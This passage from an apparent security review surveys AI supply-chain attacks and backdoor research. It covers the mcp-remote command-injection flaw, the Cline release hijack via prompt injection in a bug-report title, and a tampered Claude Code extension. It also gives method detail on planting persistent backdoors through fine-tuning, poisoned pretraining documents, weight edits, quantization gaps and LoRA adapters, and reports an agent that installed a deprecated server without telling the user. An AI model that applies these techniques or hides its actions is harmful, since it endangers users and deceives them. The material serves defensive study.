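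In mid-2025 many applications could connect only to tool servers on the same computer. The program mcp-remote let them use remote servers by passing messages between the two. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw in the program, CVE-2025-6514, that allowed a remote server to run programs on the user's machine. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in version 0.1.16.

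The attack used the login step. When mcp-remote connected, the server could require a login and supply the address of a login page, which mcp-remote then tried to open in a browser. On Windows, the library that opened the page passed the address to PowerShell, so a hostile server could put a command where the address should be and PowerShell would run it. JFrog achieved full control over commands on Windows, but on macOS and Linux it could only start programs, with limited control over what they did.

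Even if the server's operator was not hostile, an attacker on the same local network could intercept an unencrypted HTTP connection and send the user a false login address. JFrog considers this likely inside organisations, where people tend to trust nearby servers and skip encryption.

The exchange takes place while the client is connecting, before the host has any tool descriptions to show the model, so the model played no part in this. The flaw was that mcp-remote accepted what a server sent without checking it. Nobody had tampered with the package, and a user who installed a genuine copy from its real maintainer could still have been exposed.

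JFrog demonstrated the flaw by making a test machine open the Windows calculator, and it reports no real attacks. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in the flaw's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). CISA recorded that assessment 24 minutes after the entry was published, so it isn't evidence of what attackers did later.

### Hijacked releases of agent software

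An attacker who obtains a publisher's credentials can tamper with the real package instead of creating an impostor. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the Cline agent's command-line interface (CLI). *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, reports that the release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw whenever a user installed Cline. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, but the user had not asked for it.

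StepSecurity, a firm that monitors npm, detected the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline took about eight hours to replace it. Likhith (2026), writing for StepSecurity, reports roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Cline says the attacker took no user data and delivered no malicious code, and Plate (2026), who examined the release for Endor Labs, also considers the impact low. The harm Cline acknowledges is therefore unwanted software on an unknown number of machines. The attacker chose to publish this software but could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

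The token probably leaked through an AI system that Cline set up in December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could open a report, and the system inserted its title into a prompt for Claude, which had permission to run commands. In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan explains how an attacker could use this access to get the release credentials.

The title would contain an instruction for Claude to install a supposed helper tool, which was really the attacker's code. The sorting system had too few permissions for that code to publish anything directly, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the system that built Cline's nightly releases. The attacker could fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk to make GitHub delete the legitimate entries, then replace them with poisoned files. The next nightly build would load those files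 and run them with access to the publishing tokens. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the code in every attempt.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, sent several reminders and went public on 9 February after getting no useful reply. Cline removed the sorting system within half an hour and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and forwarded the information to Cline. Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens. Six days later, someone used the npm token that Cline had failed to delete.

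Some evidence supports Khan's presumption that the hijacker used the flaw. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly builds failed in an unusual way that matches the traces of Khan's own open-source tool for poisoning caches. But Khan could not establish that the intruder got in through a bug report, so the hijack is only a probable case of prompt injection.

Even if the presumption is right, the hostile text was the title of a bug report, and Cline's model read it. The people who downloaded version 2.3.0 faced an ordinary package compromise that did not require their own models to read anything, so testing those models against hostile tool descriptions would not have protected them.

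On 29 October 2026, somebody published a more harmful release, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, on Open VSX, the marketplace that serves Cursor, Windsurf and other editors that cannot use Microsoft's. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It gave the attacker a key for logging in to the machine and tried to keep a connection open for those logins. It also reported the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access tokens, presumably to help the attacker pick the most valuable machines.

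The code contained a mistake that often left remote login switched off on Macs, and the key was useless without it. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) likewise describes the connection as attempted. Cursor said that the version was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users, whom it planned to contact. That figure covers exposure, and the attacker may have entered far fewer machines.

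Fast detection can greatly limit downloads of a malicious package. On 8 October 2026 an attacker released a malicious version of the development kit for Tensorlake, a platform that runs AI agents in isolated environments. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that researchers detected it about 11 minutes later. The package averages 12,000 downloads a week, so at that rate, about 13 would have occurred before detection. Tensorlake's isolation did not protect developers, because the malware ran on their own machines during installation, before any agent had started.

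### How many public servers are unsafe

Surveys of public tool servers have found many weaknesses, which are different from attacks. The firm Glow Labs examined records of coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, one that its makers no longer maintain. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that in 98% of these sessions the agent appeared to have supplied the package's name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

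Glow Labs left out every session in which the agent picked a maintained server, so the 98% figure does not measure how often agents choose abandoned ones overall. The sessions do show that a developer who asks for "a GitHub server" may be leaving the choice of supplier to a model whose knowledge is out of date. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that it was deprecated and installed it anyway without telling the user.

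Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these old servers, and the maintainers do not plan to fix them. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent start any program on the computer in place of the browser. The user has approved only web browsing, but the application treats that approval as covering starting other programs too. This attack does depend on the model reading hostile text, but the text could come from any web page, and the server's author need not be malicious.

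The deprecated packages had more than 17.3 million npm downloads between July 2025 and the report in November 2026, though the number of users is unknown. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used the flaws. The packages cannot be removed from npm, which requires, among other conditions, that a package have fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The old GitHub server alone had 185,239.

A user may fix a tool server at one exact version, but the server usually relies on other packages, and the installer may fetch the newest versions of those. The security firm Corelight found that this happened with 23 of the 35 servers it tested (Zorz, 2026, *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*). Any of the 23 could therefore bring in a hijacked package without a change to its own version number. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for all public servers, and the result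 does not mean that any of the 23 was malicious.

As with model files, a count of malicious servers would depend on whether it included packages published for research. In June 2026 somebody published an npm package called mcp-server-postgres, a name that people might try when looking for a database tool. It sent the user's computer name and some other details to its author, who described it as a "canary" for studying such mistakes. OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, still lists it as malware and classifies it as a supply-chain attack because it sent those details without the user's consent.

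## Experiments that plant backdoors in model weights

No attacker in the cases above is known to have used poisoned weights, so the evidence on this method comes from laboratories. Researchers have trained models on poisoned examples, edited model weights directly, and prepared models whose harmful behaviour appears only after somebody quantizes them. Once an attacker publishes a backdoored model, users may train it further, compress it or run benchmarks on it, so a useful backdoor has to survive further training and compression and stay hidden from the benchmarks.

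### Training that survives the user's fine-tuning

In 2020, people who downloaded a language model usually fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on their own task, and this might overwrite anything an attacker had planted. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tested this in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* using BERT, a model mostly used to sort texts into categories. They planted backdoors designed to make BERT classify any text containing a trigger as a positive review, a harmless comment or a legitimate email. The triggers were strings such as "cf" and "mn", which would appear so rarely in a user's own data that fine-tuning would hardly change how the model represents them.

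Training the model on poisoned examples and then publishing it doesn't always work, because the user's training can pull the weights in the opposite direction. Let L_P measure how badly the model performs the backdoor, and L_FT how badly it performs the user's task. If the user takes one training step with learning rate η, the backdoor loss L_P changes by approximately

−η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

Each gradient ∇ lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a model has two weights, the backdoor's gradient is (1, −2) and the user's is (1, 1). Their dot product is 1 − 2 = −1, so a step in the user's training with η = 0.1 raises the backdoor loss by about 0.1, which weakens the backdoor.

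Kurita and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training whenever this product was negative, which steers the weights towards values at which the user's fine-tuning damages the backdoor less. They also replaced the trigger's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with the average embedding of ten words associated with the desired answer, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews.

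The attacker needs some data to estimate the user's gradient. The researchers used the user's actual dataset in one setting and a similar dataset in another, such as Yelp reviews in place of film reviews. For film reviews, the combined method worked equally well in both settings. After the user's fine-tuning, inserting one trigger made the model classify every negative test review as positive. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was about 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model.

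The method worked less well against spam filters. With the user's dataset, it got only 58% of spam through, perhaps because the emails contained many other signs of spam. Plain poisoned training got 97% through, but it lowered the filter's score on ordinary emails from 99 to 41 out of 100, which any user would notice.

The user's training settings also mattered. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the attack's success rate on film reviews dropped from 100% to 63%, or to between 50% and 56% when the attacker lacked the user's dataset. These settings also reduced the accuracy of a model without the backdoor by two points. A user could therefore weaken the backdoor by accident, but it would still work about half the time.

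In a further test, the triggers were the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia. The model classed every negative review that mentioned one of them as positive. An attacker who uses such a trigger doesn't need to insert a strange string into reviews, because customers will write the company's name themselves. But the backdoor only affected a choice between two labels, so Kurita's experiments don't show whether one that involves a series of actions would be equally durable.

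### Safety training and reinforcement learning

Chat models go through more than one round of further training. Developers also train them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Hubinger and others examined in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) whether this safety training would remove a backdoor that was already in the model. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises the design. The researchers deliberately trained models to behave deceptively when a trigger was present, then applied three standard methods:

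- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers;
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer;
- adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains the model against it.

The backdoors persisted through all three, and adversarial training taught the models to hide the behaviour better. This effect does not require deliberate deception. If the prompts used to provoke the bad behaviour lack the real trigger, training penalises the behaviour only where the trigger is absent, and a model can avoid the penalty by limiting the behaviour more strictly to prompts that contain the trigger.

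One of the planted behaviours was writing code with security flaws. In one configuration, flaws produced in response to the trigger became slightly more common during reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hubinger and others considered random noise and the model's growing coding ability as possible explanations. They also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

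*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues from the result that if safety training fails against deception researchers know about, it should do no better against deception that arises by itself. This inference is doubtful. A planted backdoor is hard to remove partly because its trigger rarely appears in training. Deception without a narrow trigger would appear on more prompts, so training would have more chances to correct it. The result is more relevant to supply-chain attacks, where an attacker chooses a narrow trigger and plants the behaviour before the developer's training begins.

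Zhan and colleagues studied that situation with coding agents built on three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a comment reading "TEST MODE" in code or a task description. When the agent saw it, it was supposed to upload a file of passwords and access keys to the attacker. The researchers trained each model on 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same programming session once with the trigger and the theft and once without either.

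They then acted as an innocent developer, fine-tuning the models on successful programming sessions and applying reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for solving tasks. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do and which software would run it, but had no access to the developer's data.

Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked in all 100 triggered test cases for every model. Fine-tuning removed most of it, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. The researchers also designed and tested PersistBD, a strengthened backdoor meant to resist fine-tuning.

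| Model | Basic backdoor after fine-tuning | Basic backdoor after reinforcement learning | PersistBD after fine-tuning | PersistBD after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure is based on 100 cases, so a change of one or two points is only one or two cases. Some changes were bigger in a second test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the session. For example, the figure for the basic backdoor rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning in the 30-billion-parameter model but stayed at 2% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhan and colleagues say the cause of these increases, and whether they would recur, is unresolved.

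PersistBD uses the same product of gradients as Kurita and colleagues did six years earlier. Before publishing the model, the attacker trains it a second time to strengthen the link between trigger and theft and to make the backdoor's gradient more compatible with the gradient from ordinary programming work. The attacker can estimate that second gradient from public programming sessions, so keeping the developer's dataset secret offers limited protection.

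Planting the basic backdoor cut the 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the developer's training did not restore it. The attack success rates do not capture this loss. Zhan and colleagues describe PersistBD as keeping performance comparable, but they mean comparable with the basic backdoor. A developer who knew the original model's score would see at once that something was wrong with the download.

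The smaller models would arouse less suspicion. The untouched 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems, while the version with PersistBD solved 9% after the developer's training. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a backdoor can persist in a weak agent, but does not show one persisting in a 30-billion-parameter agent that keeps its skill.

### Poisoned documents in the training data

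An attacker who doesn't control the published weights can still influence a model by posting documents on the web, where developers gather text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The publisher may then unknowingly release poisoned weights, and its genuine signature would not protect the user.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

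The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and repeated every run three times, which made 72 models in all. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

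The measure of success was the difference in perplexity between the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. An increase of more than 50 meant a noticeable collapse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the training data would have had to supply 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. The largest model saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

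Souly and colleagues found that the success of two other backdoors also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In one, Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. For the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, the number of poisoned examples remained the main factor even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

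Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because developers collect more text while the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays about the same. That is a fair reading of the results up to 13 billion parameters. However, the researchers put the documents straight into the training data, bypassing developers' filters, and tested the gibberish backdoor without the safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly eroded the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. Gibberish is also among the least useful outputs an attacker could want, but the researchers chose it because they could measure it in a model that had only been pretrained.

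In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both the missing training and the more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained them as agents that operate a computer by typing commands, using only clean data that included examples of safe answers. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. Since the attacker can replace the script at any time, one fixed command gives lasting control over what the agent does.

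Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The other stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change saying that files in a certain folder now require the attacker's installation step. The factual statements worked better in most configurations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can teach an agent how to use tools without correcting what it has already learned about a particular folder.

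The researchers also compared two triggers. The first was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which could work only if the attacker placed it somewhere the agent would read it. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The researchers tested the second trigger with invented paths that were not in the poisoned data.

When poison made up 0.1% of the text, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of prompts containing such a path, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the punctuation trigger, the 4-billion model produced the command for only 10.5% of prompts. Clean models never produced it, and poisoned models did so in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger. The poisoned and clean 4-billion models scored about the same on the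 final test of command-line skill.

Hu and colleagues ran every prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. They argue that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for a widely used agent, but the resulting success rates can't be compared with those of Zhan and colleagues, who tried each case once. A 92.7% success rate over 32 tries is compatible with an average rate per try as low as about 8%. For the punctuation trigger, that minimum average is about 0.35%.

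This experiment also used much more poison than the earlier study. A share of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens here, roughly 240 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts too, and the largest model still ran the command in some cases when the poison made up 0.0005% of the text, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly's amount. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to plant a command in an agent, though not to make it appear reliably.

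The backdoor's success rate was low immediately after pretraining because the model had not yet learned to hold a conversation. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format and raised the rate to 92.0%, where it stayed almost level, ending at 92.7%. A user who tried the right trigger on the base model could therefore conclude that it was safe, then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data.

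### Editing a few layers directly

An attacker who already has a finished model can avoid most of this training. Each layer of a language model contains a small network that works somewhat like a table of facts. Its first part turns the text so far, such as "The CEO of Apple is", into a list of numbers called a key, k. A weight matrix W then converts the key into a value, v = Wk, which pushes the model towards an answer. To change the answer for one key k* to a new value v*, an editor can replace W with

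W' = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying W' by k* gives exactly v*, and any key at right angles to k* gives the same result as before. The update has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the security firm Mithril Security, used a method of this kind, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to show how an attacker could spread misinformation. *PoisonGPT* describes how they altered GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. ROME changes the matrix W in a layer that is important for recalling facts. The only data they supplied was the statement that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon.

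The firm uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, a misspelling of EleutherAI. The page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. But according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, the page did not reveal that the model would give false information. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the firm announced what it had done.

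The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Huynh and Hardouin use this to argue that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits. The example supports their argument less than it seems to, because a test of toxic language would not be expected to reveal a falsehood about the moon landing. It does illustrate that a benchmark can find a planted falsehood only if it happens to include a question about it. Their company was also developing a product to certify where models come from, so it had an interest in presenting testing as hopeless.

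PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked, without any trigger. A backdoor is harder to plant by editing, because the model represents a trigger differently in every sentence, so a single key cannot stand for it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, solved this with 15 example texts. They inserted the trigger "tq" at a random place in each text and recorded the key it produced there. They then searched for the value that would make the model most likely to give the attacker's answer. The backdoor's part of the edit is

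Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the trigger's keys, and R is the gap between the values the attacker wants and those the model now produces. C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. It is large in directions that ordinary text often uses, so its inverse keeps the edit small there, which protects the model's other knowledge. A similar edit based on clean copies of the examples protects the model's performance on the target task.

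BadEdit spreads the change over three neighbouring layers (5 to 7 in GPT-J and 15 to 17 in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL). In GPT-J, layer 5 makes a third of the change, layer 6 makes half of what remains and layer 7 makes the rest. The edit took about six minutes for GPT-J and two for GPT2-XL.

On film reviews, the trigger made both GPT2-XL and GPT-J answer "Negative" every time. Without the trigger, GPT-J's accuracy went from 64.2% before the edit to 64.3% after it, and its score on an unrelated question-answering test went from 55.6 to 55.5. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same 15 examples instead reduced the question-answering score to 37.5. After the researchers fine-tuned the edited models on the full clean training data for two tasks, the backdoor still worked at least 99.9% of the time in GPT2-XL and at least 85% in GPT-J.

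The attack's success rate on GPT-J fell from 100% to 58% when the researchers replaced "Negative" with "Bad" in the labels the model could choose from. The edit had apparently tied the trigger partly to a particular word rather than to the idea of a bad review. Common words also made poorer triggers than rare ones. Both models are old, too, and GPT-J's 64% accuracy on the two-way film reviews was not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so it had little ability for an edit to damage.

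Li and colleagues had some success on newer models, including Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, where the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. But in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested representative attacks with the same hardware and measures, and found that weight-editing attacks that succeed on earlier models are less effective on modern open ones. Another attack failed entirely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although in earlier work on larger models a backdoor planted in one language had carried over almost perfectly to others. Because the models differ in size, the failure limits where the earlier result applies but does not refute it.

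The same survey found that attacks do not become steadily more successful as models get larger. Zhan's basic backdoor fits that finding because it survived best in the middle-sized model, although the largest model came from a later generation. Hu's pretraining attack grew stronger with each increase in size, but its three models shared the same design and training recipe. A user cannot tell from size alone whether a model would keep a backdoor.

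### Backdoors that appear after quantization

A model can also be harmless in the form its author publishes and harmful in the form people use. If quantization rounds the weights to a simple grid with a step of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can exploit this freedom in three steps:

1. Train a model to misbehave. Suppose one of its weights ends up at 0.27, which rounds to 0.3.
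2. Work out how far each weight can move without rounding to a different value. For this weight, the range is 0.25 to 0.35.
3. Train the model again to behave well, but keep every weight inside its range. This weight might move to 0.34.

The final model behaves well at full precision because billions of small changes to its weights have undone the harmful training. Quantization triggers the backdoor by rounding those changes away. For example, 0.27 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so a change from one to the other disappears and the harmful behavior returns.

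Researchers demonstrated this on simple rounding methods in 2024. The most popular GGUF formats, k-quants, are harder to attack because their grid is not fixed. The conversion program divides the weights into blocks of 16 or 32 and searches for the step size, and in some formats also the starting point, that best fits each block. It then rounds those settings using values shared by a group of 256 weights. Retraining the model can therefore move the grid. If changes to other weights in the block shrank the best step to 0.09, the weight of 0.34 would lie between grid points at 0.27 and 0.36, and would round to the fourth point instead of the third. Enough such errors would destroy the hidden behaviour.

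Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, got around this problem by using ranges that are probably safe. They quantized the malicious model once and let each weight move only between its original value and its rounded one (0.27 to 0.30 in the example). A weight that moves towards its grid point usually still rounds to it, even if the grid shifts slightly. They also froze the largest and smallest weights in each block, and all the weights in the blocks that determine the shared settings, which left 75% to 82% of the weights free to move.

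Freezing was essential. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker wanted a four-bit copy to mention McDonald's in its answers, and it did so 78.1% of the time with freezing, compared with 4.7% without. On simple rounding methods, where the researchers could compute both, the ranges were three to four times narrower than the exact ones, but they still left enough room to hide the behaviour.

The main results for the same model, in a common four-bit format, were as follows.

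| Share of outputs | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, four-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

The published model wrote safer code than the original, so a careful user might prefer it. The four-bit copy scored only slightly lower than the full-precision model on general knowledge and programming, a loss people already expect from compression. Egashira and colleagues could also target nine GGUF formats with a single model, though the effects were weaker in some. The method carried over only partly to two other families of quantization, where the models still wrote insecure code but mentioned McDonald's in barely 1% of answers.

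A user cannot detect this attack by repeating the GGUF conversion and comparing the results. That check would catch a converter who tampered with the file, but here even an honest conversion produces the same harmful model.

The harmful behaviour needs no secret word, so it appears in ordinary use, and a user who tests the quantized file rather than the original has a fair chance of seeing it. A model that mentions McDonald's in most of its answers would be easy to notice. Insecure code is a more realistic danger because the program may still run well, and many users never check it for security flaws.

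Anyone converting a model can also add a little random noise to the weights first, which pushes many of them out of the ranges that the attacker prepared. For Llama 3.1 8B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 was enough to restore the original model's level of code security, but a standard deviation of 0.001 began to damage its general ability. Qwen2.5 3B needed the larger amount. The right amount depended more on the model than on the format, and Egashira and colleagues could find it only by trial and error.

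## Experiments on tampered LoRA adapters and their detection

An attacker can add a backdoor to a LoRA adapter without changing the base model's weights, so checking the base model against its publisher's checksum won't reveal the tampering. Researchers have measured how little poisoned data such an attack needs, and have also added backdoors to adapters that other people trained. Detectors for these backdoors have worked well on the adapters used to calibrate them, but unreliably on others.

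### A filter that ignores one citation

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small chat model, into a prompt-injection filter that labels each message INJECTION or BENIGN. A firm might download such an adapter to protect its own assistant. If the adapter had a backdoor, anyone who knew its trigger could get hostile messages past the filter.

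Lelle used a public dataset of 546 training messages and 116 test messages, 60 of them injections. To poison the training set, Lelle copied some of its injections, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy and labelled the copies BENIGN. (RFCs are numbered documents that describe internet standards.) The originals stayed in the set with the correct label, so apart from the label, only the citation distinguished each copied hostile message from its original.

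The adapters had rank 16 and updated seven weight matrices in each of the model's 28 layers. Four of these matrices belong to attention, which combines information from different words, and three belong to the feed-forward network, which ROME and BadEdit alter.

With 25 poisoned examples, 4.4% of the enlarged training set, the adapter classified all 60 test injections as harmless when the citation preceded them. Its clean accuracy was 95.7%, the same as an adapter trained without poisoned examples, so a user who ran the standard test would have seen no difference.

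With 10 or fewer poisoned examples, the trigger worked on at most one of the 60 injections. To test intermediate counts, Lelle trained three adapters at each count from 15 to 24, with a different random seed for each.

| Poisoned examples | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 31% |
| 17 | 39% |
| 19 | 56% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 21 | 79% |
| 22 | 69% |
| 23 | 92% |
| 24 | 94% |

The drop at 22 is probably noise, since results varied more there than at any other count. Lelle attributes this variation to the choice of injections to copy, some of which may teach the backdoor better than others. That may be right, but the seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment cannot separate these causes. The 100% figure for 25 examples comes from a single training run, although the results for 23 and 24 make it believable.

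The attack needed fewer poisoned examples on a larger base model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, 10 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 85%, and 15 gave 96%. A smaller adapter weakened the attack. When Lelle halved the adapter's rank to 8 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and used 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 53% of the time, while clean accuracy stayed at 96%. Users can't rely on a low rank for protection, because the attacker chooses the rank.

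### What the adapter learned to recognise

Lelle next tried 42 phrases in front of the test injections to see which would set off the backdoor. The results below are for the adapter with 25 poisoned examples.

| Phrase before the injection | Labelled BENIGN |
|---|---|
| The trained citation | 100% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 92% |
| RFCs without a section number | 81% |
| ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST documents, with a section number | 20% |
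| The same kinds of document, without a section number | 16% |
| Legal citations | 3% |
| A section number alone | 3% |
| Random rare words | 3% |

The adapter had apparently learned to react to the single token "RFC", rather than to a general pattern such as a technical authority followed by a section number, as Lelle had expected. The section number hardly mattered, and citations with the same form had little effect unless they contained "RFC".

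"RFC" alone was enough to tell the poisoned copies from the originals, so training did not require the model to learn the exact citation. Lelle had not added any correctly labelled injections with other RFC numbers, which might have taught the model to distinguish between the numbers. Weaker backdoors depended more on the exact citation. With 20 poisoned examples, the trained citation worked 53% of the time and other RFCs with section numbers only 26%.

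An attacker can therefore vary the trigger after publishing the adapter by citing another RFC. Testing only general kinds of citation could still reveal this adapter's backdoor. A clean adapter almost never passed an injection that followed an ISO or NIST citation, so a rate of 20% would stand out to anyone who measured it. Lelle's claim that such tests would miss the backdoor entirely is too strong here.

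The backdoor may not depend on "RFC" in other base models. When Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B on the same poisoned data, two of the three resulting adapters responded to the first word of the citation instead. They let through 84% to 90% of injections after phrases that began with "per", but only 6% to 10% after other phrases. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as meaningless filler, worked at least 85% of the time, because Llama splits "perfunctory" into tokens that start with the same "per". The third adapter's backdoor was weak and succeeded at most 30% of the time on the trained citation.

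Lelle also trained three Qwen adapters with a longer trigger, a claim made mostly of common words that an administrator had authorised an override. It worked 79% of the time on average. The adapters still reacted when Lelle changed the verb or the last character, but not to RFCs or any other kind of phrase on the list. A user guessing at triggers therefore has to allow for both the attacker's wording and which part of it the base model picks up. Lelle could not explain why the two models picked up different words.

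### Merging a backdoor into another adapter

Lelle's attacker needs training data for the filter's ordinary task. An attacker can avoid needing that data by merging a backdoor into a popular adapter and publishing the result as a copy or an improved version.

Suppose that a task adapter and a backdoor adapter both update the same weight matrix W. If the attacker adds the two updates, the matrix turns an input x into

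Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

where B₁A₁ is the task update and B₂A₂ the backdoor (with any scaling included). The merge works well if B₂A₂x is close to zero for ordinary inputs and large for inputs with the trigger. The adapters interfere if the backdoor update also changes the results for ordinary inputs, or if the task update cancels it when the trigger appears. Adding the small matrices themselves, instead of their products, creates a further problem, because

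(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and nobody trained the last two terms to do anything useful.

*LoRATK*, by Liu, Zhong and others (2025), reduces the interference by putting the backdoor in the feed-forward matrices and the task adapter in the attention matrices, so the two updates are never added to the same matrix. They can still affect each other indirectly, since each layer's feed-forward network processes the output of attention. This separation lets an attacker train a backdoor once and add it to many task adapters.

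When researchers re-tested the LoRATK attack in 2026, one model's refusal rate fell from 98–99% to 9–10%. Another model already refused almost nothing, so its result provides little evidence about how well the backdoor stops refusals.

In an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Dong and others deliberately over-poisoned an adapter, training it on so much poisoned data that the backdoor became very strong. Over-poisoned adapters also misbehave when the trigger is absent, so they merged it with a clean adapter, which is supposed to restore ordinary behaviour while leaving enough of the backdoor in place.

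Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, tried to control that weakness. Their attack, CBA, needs only the adapter's published weights and settings and a description of its task. It has three stages:

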